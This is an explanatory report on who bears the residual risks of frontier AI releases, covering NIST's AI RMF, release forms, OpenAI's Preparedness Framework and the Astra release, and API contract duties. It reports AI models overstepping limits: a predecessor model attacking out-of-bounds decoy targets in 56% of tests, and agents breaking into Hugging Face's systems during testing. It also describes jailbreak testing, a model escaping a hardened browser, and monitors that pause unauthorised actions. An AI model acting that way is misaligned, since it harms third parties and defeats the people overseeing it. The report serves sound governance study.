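# Responsibility for residual risks that frontier AI releases pass to downstream parties

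## What is a residual risk, and how does it pass to someone else?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken measures against a hazard. The term comes from engineering and corporate risk management, and it applies to nearly any product. Some passengers still die in cars with seat belts, and a medicine can have side effects at the correct dose.

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, leave residual risks too. The company that trains and releases such a model (the developer) first tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an intruder break into computer networks. It then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching for misuse, or restricting who has access. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The developer can keep working on some of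 the remaining risk after release, but it leaves the rest to others, including businesses that build products on the model, people who download it, and members of the public who may never have heard of it. A passed-on risk is a residual risk that the developer knows about and leaves someone else to control.

### Four responses to a risk

The usual definition of residual risk is "risk remaining after risk treatment", from Guide 73, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) 2009 vocabulary of risk management. "Treatment" means whatever an organisation does in response to a risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and explains it in the framework's first chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023). NIST measures the size of a risk by combining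 how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be.

Take a manufacturer of metal presses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one operator in 100 injures a hand each year on a press without a guard, and one in 1,000 on a press with one. The manufacturer has four possible responses, which NIST calls avoiding, mitigating, transferring and accepting:

- It can avoid the risk by not selling the press.
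- It can mitigate the risk by fitting the guard, which leaves a residual risk of one in 1,000.
- It can transfer the risk, by selling the press without its guard to a buyer who agrees to fit one, or by insuring itself against claims.
- It can accept the risk, by deciding that one in 100 is tolerable and selling the press as it is.

Only avoiding or mitigating the risk directly reduces the number of hand injuries. Insurance changes who pays for the injuries, and the buyer's promise prevents them only once someone fits a guard.

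ISO's own list is longer. BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, a wiki entry that reproduces the Guide 73 text, has seven items, including "sharing the risk with another party or parties" and "retaining the risk by informed decision". An informed decision differs from neglect because somebody has to have looked at the risk and decided to keep it. *Three Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), offers much the same options but ties the choice to the hierarchy of controls, the safety profession's ranking of measures. Removing the hazard is at the top, physical guards come below that, and warnings and training are further down. By that ranking, a manufacturer who relies on a warning sticker when it could have fitted a guard has chosen the weaker measure.

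ISO's Guide 73, as reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. ISO likewise wrote its newer vocabulary, *Risk management* (2022), for "risks faced by organizations". An organisation's objectives can include the safety of strangers, and Guide 73 mentions health, safety and environmental goals as examples. But a company that counted only its own losses could consider a hazard dealt with once an insurer had taken on the cost, even if the hazard still injured just as many people. NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, and it describes residual risk as affecting "end users or affected individuals and communities". This wider sense is the useful one for AI releases, since most of the people who could be harmed are outside the company.

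### What NIST asks organisations to write down

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts its advice into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and splits each into numbered outcomes. Two of these directly concern passed-on risk. Under MANAGE 1.3, an organisation plans and documents its responses to the risks it has itself "deemed high priority", choosing among the four options above. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the negative residual risks to "both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". A downstream acquirer is anyone who obtains the system from the organisation, such as a firm that buys it to put inside its own product.

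MANAGE 1.4 also contains a second definition of residual risk, "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which doesn't quite match the one from Guide 73. The remaining one in 1,000 on a guarded press arguably isn't "unmitigated", because the manufacturer did mitigate it. Read literally, the definition would let a developer leave every partly treated risk out of the record, and developers have partly treated nearly all the serious risks of a frontier model. NIST probably doesn't intend this. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests marking residual risks as accepted, transferred or "subject to minimal mitigation". These labels still leave no obvious place for a risk that the developer has cut heavily but not removed.

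The Playbook also suggests that organisations set up procedures for disclosing residual risks to downstream actors, and that they tell those actors the requirements for safe operation, the known limitations and any suggested warning labels. NIST expects such documentation to make the provider think through the risks of deploying the product and to inform end users of what could go wrong.

Neither benefit amounts to control. A developer could meet MANAGE 1.4 in full with a page stating that its model can help write malicious code and that customers should monitor for this. Customers don't have to read the page or monitor anything, and the developer doesn't have to check whether they do. The Playbook does suggest recording who will maintain, monitor and update the system once it is in use. This comes closer to assigning the work, but an organisation can record a name without asking whether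 that person has the means to do it.

Other outcomes are more demanding. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that its residual risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk the organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. NIST also advises organisations to stop development and deployment where risks are unacceptable, such as catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. Law or industry norms may set one, and otherwise the organisation defines a reasonable level for itself. This test suits passed-on risks poorly, because it considers how much risk the organisation is ready to bear when someone else will bear it.

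NIST's framework is voluntary, and organisations may choose which outcomes to apply. It is also under revision. A notice on the web edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) refers to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not change MANAGE 1.3 or 1.4, but the revision could go further. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure while it prepared "targeted modifications". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency renamed along with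 much of its AI work and last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. NIST does not seem to have published a revised text by December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still current.

### Who is downstream

Several parties can stand between a developer and the person who suffers harm. Suppose a software firm uses a developer's model to build an assistant for hospital wards. If the firm accesses the model over a network through a programming interface (API), it is an API customer, and the developer or a cloud company keeps the model's weights (its numerical parameters). The firm is also an integrator because it puts the model inside its own product. If it trains the model further on medical records, it becomes a downstream modifier. The hospital buys the product, a nurse uses it, and a patient receives the wrong dose.

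The patient in this story is a bystander, who accepts no terms of use, sees no documentation and can't switch the assistant off. A company whose network an intruder attacks with a model's help is in the same position. NIST recognises that the people harmed "are not always direct users of a system", and under MAP 5.1 an organisation documents the likelihood and size of impacts, including those on individuals and communities. MEASURE 3.3 covers channels for affected communities to report problems, and MANAGE 4.3 covers telling them about incidents. But MANAGE 1.4, on documenting residual risks, covers only acquirers and end users. An organisation that followed these outcomes to the letter would therefore study the danger to bystanders beforehand and tell them about incidents afterwards, without having to record what danger remained for them when it released the system.

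The best argument for passing some risks on is that downstream firms know things that developers don't. NIST observes that a developer often doesn't know what others will do with its system. The ward-software firm knows which drugs the nurses handle and who checks the doses. But NIST adds that a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks different from those the developer had in mind. Because the firm knows the ward and the developer knows the model, a wrong dose may come from something that neither could see alone.

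### What the developer can still do after release

The form of release largely determines how much control the developer gives up. The table shows the usual arrangement, but contracts and privacy settings change the details.

| Release form | See use | Filter requests and answers | Patch | Cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Yes, within its privacy rules | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, account by account |
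| API | Sees the traffic, unless a contract limits logging; sees little of the customer's finished product | Yes, and the customer can add filters of its own | Yes, though customers may stay on an older version for a time | Yes, for the customer; seldom for one of the customer's users |
| Cloud host | Often little, since the host handles the traffic | Only as far as the host runs the filters | Supplies a new version, which the host installs | Through the host |
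| Limited access | As for the API or cloud host behind it, with fewer users to watch | Yes, though vetted users may get looser filters | Yes | Yes, and it can refuse applicants from the start |
| Open weights | Only on copies it runs itself | Not on other people's copies | Can publish a new version; old copies keep working | No |

The term "limited access" describes who can use a model, but doesn't necessarily specify where it runs. If a developer gives the weights to a few chosen partners, it has nearly as little technical control as it would after an open-weight release, and it has to rely on a contract because it can't shut off access.

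The columns depend on each other. A developer that can't see misuse won't know whom to cut off, so an API customer whose use isn't logged has more freedom than the "yes" in the last column suggests. An open-weight model keeps its refusal training when it is released, but anyone with the weights and some skill can try to train it away. Although the developer may have a legal claim against somebody who breaks the licence, it can't recall the copy.

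MANAGE 2.4 calls for an organisation to have mechanisms ready to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. A developer can do this alone for its own app. But it can't deactivate copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, so each person running a copy becomes the only one who can turn it off.

### Four ways of passing a risk on

A warning is the easiest way for a developer to pass on a residual risk. The developer describes the hazard in its instructions for customers or in the system card, the document it publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. This works if the right person reads the warning, understands it and can act on it. The United States does not yet have an agreed format for such documents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes NIST's first attempt at templates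 for public-facing AI documentation, which was open for comment until 16 September 2026.

A developer can use a contract to forbid certain uses, require an integrator to keep a filter switched on, or make the customer pay if a third party sues. The Playbook suggests looking for risk-transfer arrangements in insurance policies, warranties and contracts. A contract gives the customer a stronger reason to act than a warning does, but it binds only those who agreed to it. A developer that can't observe the customer's product will also mostly learn of a breach after something has gone wrong. Buyers have complaints about contracts too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

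The developer can also supply a safety tool, such as a separate program that screens requests or monitoring software that the customer runs. This is an improvement on a warning because the buyer no longer has to design a safeguard. But some buyers won't install the tool because it slows their work, and a filter that performed well in the developer's tests may do worse on a hospital's or bank's traffic. The useful measure is therefore how much harm the tool prevents among everyone who receives the model, including those who never install it.

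The last way is to leave a risk out of the review without telling anyone. The developer's reviewers assess the model as the developer will serve it, and leave out, for instance, what happens once others train it further. Whoever approves the release then sees a low residual risk, because the review excluded the larger one. This counts as passing on a risk if the reviewers knew about the hazard and excluded it, but not if nobody could have foreseen it. NIST offers a partial remedy in MEASURE 1.1, under which organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, so that there is at least a record of the exclusion. It also says the map function should help organisations anticipate risks "beyond intended use", which a review limited to intended use fails to do. This is probably the worst of the four ways for the people downstream, because they have no warning, promise or tool,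 and no reason to suspect that they need one.

### Three senses of responsibility

People who argue over who is "responsible" for a passed-on risk often mean different things by the word. One meaning is the duty to prevent, which determines who must act before anyone is harmed. Another is the duty to inform, which determines who must tell whom about the hazard and in how much detail. A third is liability after harm, which determines who pays or faces a penalty.

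The three can fall on different parties. With the press, the employer who bought it might have to fit the guard, the manufacturer might have to tell the employer that the guard is missing, and a court might make either or both compensate the operator. Product-safety law has detailed rules on when a manufacturer may leave the buyer to fit a guard. Under strict liability rules, a party can be liable even if it took care. A company can also neglect a clear duty to prevent harm and never pay compensation, because it has gone bankrupt or because the victim can't prove where the harm came from.

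A good warning may discharge the duty to inform, but it doesn't show that the recipient can prevent the harm. A clause making the customer pay for harm moves the cost between two companies, but it makes bystanders no safer, and an injured bystander may still have a claim against either company. A developer that writes "the customer is responsible for safe use" could mean that the customer has been warned, can prevent the harm, or will pay for it, and may have secured only the last.

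NIST's framework says that everyone involved shares "responsibilities for designing, developing, and deploying a trustworthy AI system", but not who has to do what when one party could prevent a harm and another profits from the release. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on the findings of the May workshop, lists clearer responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. ("SI", from "super intelligence", is NIST's new abbreviation for AI.)

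## What do AI companies' approval bodies do with a risk they have found but not removed?

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much residual risk it will tolerate. At a frontier AI company, that decision belongs to an approval body, the committee or executive with the power to allow a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, compares the policies that many developers have published on how they decide. It finds that each policy takes its own approach, but that they share commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, to test models in ways that don't understate their abilities, and to have internal and external oversight of how the company carries out the policy. The evidence these bodies receive comes mostly from the companies themselves. Business Standard's *As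 AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of the testing in-house.

OpenAI's policy describes in detail the steps a single decision goes through. The company issued a trial version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI notes that its two main reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track. In September 2026 OpenAI used version 2 to approve the release of Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

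### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). In each, a model's capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and requires them during development too if the model is Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model.

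The review starts with a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's staff decide which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold, then run automated tests. They test a version that almost never refuses, with the best settings and tools available, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could achieve. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, as it did with its gpt-oss models, the testers should also try training the model further. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

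The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. From these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

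The next document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, notes the limitations of that evidence, and assesses the residual risk. OpenAI used to judge safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, but it now calls that method flawed. One likely reason is that a model can refuse a direct test question and still answer a user who has found a way around the safeguards.

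OpenAI published some of this evidence for Astra too. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's training failed to stop about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on separate classifiers, account checks and investigations to catch those. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment with decoys, to test whether they would attack out-of-bounds targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

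With both reports in hand, the SAG can make one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it recommends deployment.
- It needs more evidence on how well the safeguards work.
- The safeguards fall short, and it recommends better ones or a different form of release, such as access for fewer people.

None of these is a finding that someone else is responsible for controlling a risk. If the SAG recommends deployment and some risk remains, the framework has no separate step for asking who will face that risk or what they could do about it.

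OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". This step is risk acceptance, the recorded decision that a residual risk is low enough to proceed. The same leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require either to review every release.

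The person who accepts the risk also runs the company that gains from the release. The people most exposed to an Astra-assisted attack, such as the owners of badly defended networks, take no part in any stage of the approval. The SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion, and OpenAI says it will work with outside testers, when available, on some models. These experts and testers can improve the evidence, but they don't decide how much risk third parties should bear.

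OpenAI commits to publishing some of the record. For major releases, it will disclose the scope of its tests, the capability results and its reasons for deploying. For models above the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this. OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing its assessment of residual risk, although the reasons for deploying could include it. A customer could therefore learn what the model can do and what safeguards it has without learning what risk remains. This falls short of NIST's MANAGE 1.4, under which an organisation documents residual risks for the people who acquire its system.

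### What counts as "sufficiently minimized"

The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize". If one Safeguards Report estimated the yearly chance of a severe attack at one in 1,000 and another estimated it at one in 100,000, the SAG could approve both models or reject both and still comply with the framework.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after version 2 came out, credits the new text with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance.

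Relying on judgement is defensible here because nobody has a long record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. A figure such as one in 100,000 could be little more than a guess. OpenAI also gives examples of the evidence it might use, including how much effort outside testers need to break a safeguard, how often monitors catch misuse, and how quickly staff close a new loophole. It calls these examples illustrative and doesn't promise to apply them to any particular launch.

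OpenAI could be more exact about what it can measure, though, by publishing its "efficacy thresholds". Under the framework, staff identify one for each safeguard, which is the level of performance it must reach. *Path to Astra* gives Astra's 91.5% refusal rate but not the rate it needed, so an outsider can't tell whether the model passed easily, barely passed, or had no fixed threshold to meet.

### Harms below the severity floor

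The process covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model helped criminals shut down a regional hospital network, killing dozens of patients and causing $5 billion in damage, the harm would be well below both thresholds.

OpenAI says that its wider safety measures cover many risks below the floor, and that it set the floor high so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size. An advisory group that had to weigh every possible misuse of a chatbot might well spend less time on pandemics. But the framework doesn't require a Safeguards Report or a finding from the SAG on a risk below the floor before release. Whatever other process handles that risk, the framework doesn't guarantee that someone senior has looked at what remains and accepted it.

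OpenAI also doesn't say whether harms from separate events can be added together to meet the floor in its definition, or whether a single event has to meet it. For example, if a model contributes to 1,000 separate frauds that cost $300 million each, the total is $300 billion.

OpenAI tracks a capability that could cause severe harm only if it meets four other conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be "net new", meaning people couldn't have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last condition weighs against tracking slow harms, where the damage builds up over years and each step looks reversible. Developers can also most easily leave these harms to schools, regulators or courts, since there seems to be time for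 them to respond.

### Where other people's behaviour enters the review

Some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on what other people do. Under its framework, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm: they can't get dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people who receive the model won't use it dangerously. OpenAI can support the third argument, "trust-based access", with identity checks, special usage rules for particular groups, and a release that starts small and widens.

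Astra's most advanced cyber features follow this pattern. OpenAI planned to give them first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. The safeguard then depends partly on each security firm with access. If an employee lends out an account or an intruder steals it, the argument for a low residual risk weakens. OpenAI keeps some control because it can monitor and close the account.

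Astra's users also help guard against the model's own misbehaviour. A monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions and pauses tasks that may go beyond what the user authorised. In ChatGPT, or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before Astra continues. Over the API, the task stops. The review in ChatGPT can pass risk to users, who may have to make the final decision without understanding the command on the screen.

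The framework has a good standard for this situation, but only as an illustrative example. If a safeguard relies on people responding to warnings, OpenAI might use studies to show that users with the relevant expertise reliably understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. *Path to Astra* cites no such study. The standard would be worth making compulsory and extending to any safeguard that a downstream party has to operate.

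Competitors' behaviour enters the review as well. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, together with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A separate clause deals with marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then three conditions apply:

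- OpenAI assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in what other developers release. To illustrate the case for it with invented numbers, suppose that a rival's unprotected model leads to 100 serious cyberattacks a year. OpenAI's model would add one attack with strict safeguards and three with looser ones. The looser safeguards would raise the total from 101 to 103, about 2%, and might spare thousands of honest programmers needless refusals. An attacker whom OpenAI turned away could often use the rival's model instead.

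But the two extra victims are just as badly off as they would be in a world with no other attacks. The clause measures the change against a total that somebody else has made worse, so the same absolute increase looks smaller as the world becomes more dangerous. A third company could also point to OpenAI's looser safeguards and relax its own, and each such step might look negligible by itself. The third condition slows this down by requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But it doesn't set a minimum, so safeguards can keep getting weaker as long as each company stays slightly ahead of a rival.

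The assumption that attackers would switch to a rival's model also needs checking. That model may cost more, work less well or have different users, and its developer may soon repair the safeguards. The assumption is more likely to hold if the rival has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, but it is required only when OpenAI explicitly reduces its requirements. The SAG also considers the baseline risk in every ordinary review, and the framework does not require it to tell anyone how much weight it gave that risk. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an approval without OpenAI invoking the clause.

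### The removal of persuasion

The 2023 version of the framework also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI removed it in 2025 and gave two quite different reasons.

OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving persuasion risks out of its framework. The first is that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The second is that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI points to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, and to its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. It also bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools,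 and investigates influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's argument for no longer tracking persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but objects to relying on one at the dangerous end of the scale. Under the 2023 version, a model reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and he doubts that any society could cope with that, even with advance notice. He extends the point to the High level and says OpenAI shouldn't get to "pass the buck". He adds that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. When he put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models, its output included a recommendation to bring persuasion back at least as a research category.

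I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, and that most readers of the framework would agree, because OpenAI doesn't apply its reasoning to other dangers. Biological attacks also require a response from society, including vaccines, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. For Critical biological capability, OpenAI lists work on public policy and pandemic preparedness. It does that work alongside the thresholds and safeguards, and nobody at the company seems to have proposed replacing them with pandemic planning.

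The argument that the harm is too small is stronger, since today's persuasive models may well be far from causing thousands of deaths. But OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the "Research Categories", which version 2 of its Preparedness Framework created for capabilities that might lead to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there.

The societal measures that OpenAI names also cover only part of the problem. A voter can learn from a provenance label that a machine made a video, but a label does little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot and is gradually persuaded by it.

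OpenAI still has its usage rules, investigations and Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and wants models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text. These measures may reduce manipulation, but OpenAI no longer requires itself to stop before a release, measure how persuasive the model is, and have a named person accept the remaining risk.

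### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI covered manipulation again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI transparency and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap but cover different harms and describe the decision differently.

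| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
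| Test for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin |
| Written record | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | A justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which it may stop holding |

The second document covers the hospital attack with dozens of deaths and $5 billion in damage, which fell below the first document's minimum. To judge whether a residual risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm, whether the safeguards are proportionate, and which of several capability tiers the model has reached. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until added measures have reduced it. The company is also cautious in borderline cases, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

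The lower floor may change less than it seems to. The upper two tiers for cyber and for biological and chemical capability largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the older framework. A model that gives material help to hackers using familiar methods belongs in the lowest cyber tier, even though such methods can easily cause more than $1 billion in losses. The lower floor brings more harms into the assessment, but OpenAI doesn't say which safeguards each tier requires or what level of risk is acceptable, so it's unclear how strictly it will judge them.

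OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it. It believes measures such as monitoring after deployment may work better than testing the model beforehand. This is sensible for influence operations, because a single request for a news article looks the same whether it comes from a journalist or a propagandist, and the pattern is visible only across many accounts. But OpenAI can't monitor downloaded copies of open-weight models, and it often can't see traffic on a cloud host.

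The written justification could be very useful for passed-on risks. Suppose a release is safe enough only while integrators keep a filter switched on. OpenAI could record this as a condition of approval and would then know what to watch for. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. The framework doesn't say that OpenAI will tell integrators that the approval depends on them, or that anyone will check the filter.

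One chapter, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American operating company, responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the European code, and its board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. The chapter ends by referring to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on who makes decisions, and doesn't mention API customers, integrators, cloud hosts or users.

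This is unsurprising in a document about OpenAI's legal duties. On a favorable reading, if no downstream party has a listed duty, OpenAI can't easily claim later that the framework made a customer responsible for preventing a disaster. But in practice customers still help reduce the risk when they review a paused task or guard an account with special access. They can't tell from the chapter which of their precautions OpenAI took into account when it decided that the residual risk was acceptable.

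### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. A release review couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been running its monitoring on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

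OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, with outside organisations involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of a document mostly dating from 2023, although version 2 of the framework was only 16 months old.

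OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company is still working on a framework for safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In mid-November, Business Standard still described OpenAI as testing its models under the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 text therefore appears to remain in force.

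OpenAI's practice now goes beyond the text. The company runs detectors on the internal activity of its stronger models during training and testing with tools, which pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that the company believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and that a model must now pass a safety review before each move from research to internal use to release.

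These changes should help bystanders without asking anything of them. The changes mostly concern the period when OpenAI still has the model on its own computers. OpenAI has announced much less about what happens once customers have it, apart from the extra monitoring that came with Astra.

With Astra, events also departed from the 2025 text. In that text OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused much of the work on the model, continued other parts under stricter controls, and resumed its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Whether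 OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on whether the requirements it drew up during those weeks count as a specified standard. *Path to Astra* explains what the safeguards had to achieve against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. But OpenAI wrote the standard while preparing the release to which the standard would apply, and an agreed framework should prevent that.

Review by the advisers may also be becoming optional. Under the 2025 text, the SAG reviews every deployment that falls within the framework. The November post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. A blog post doesn't amend the framework, and the phrase could be careless, but the same wording in the next version would be a real change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this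 process, in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

Still, OpenAI will sometimes refuse to accept a residual risk. In the November post, it said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it cleared in September, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

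## What is left to API customers and integrators, and can they control it?

When a business uses a model through an API, the developer can usually still filter requests, patch the model and close accounts. The customer takes on contractual duties and any risk that those duties and the developer's safeguards don't remove.

### What the contracts require

OpenAI's services agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their account, including what end users do through the customer's own application. This clause appears both in the copy that the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) and in the version cited as OpenAI (2025).

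The more specific duties are in the usage policies, which both OpenAI and Anthropic revised in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and *Under 18 API Guidance* add duties for particular products and users.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
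|---|---|---|
| Human review | A qualified person reviews advice to individuals, or decisions about them, in eleven areas, including medicine, credit and hiring | A human reviews high-stakes actions in sensitive areas; a licensed professional is involved where tailored advice needs a licence |
| Disclosure | People learn that AI helped produce the advice or decision; chatbots that deal with the public identify themselves as AI | Customers may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials |
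| Minors | Extra guidelines for products that serve minors | "Reasonable steps", which may include content filters, monitoring, escalation of high-risk conversations and age checks |
| Agents | Customers answer for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems | Users of OpenAI's own agent features supply oversight suited to the task |
| Machines | A qualified person can stop the equipment at any time, and its safety limits work independently of the model | Human review covers critical infrastructure and product safety components |

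Anthropic has widened its rule on human review. In 2025 the rule applied only to consumer products and exempted dealings between businesses. It now covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation, including a firm that sells hiring software to employers. Anthropic allows some exceptions. For example, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review where the law permits, but a person must review a reduced payment.

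Both companies invite reports of harmful outputs, but neither usage policy requires integrators to report injuries or to test their finished products before launch. Anthropic does ask customers who connect a model to hardware to work out what could go wrong.

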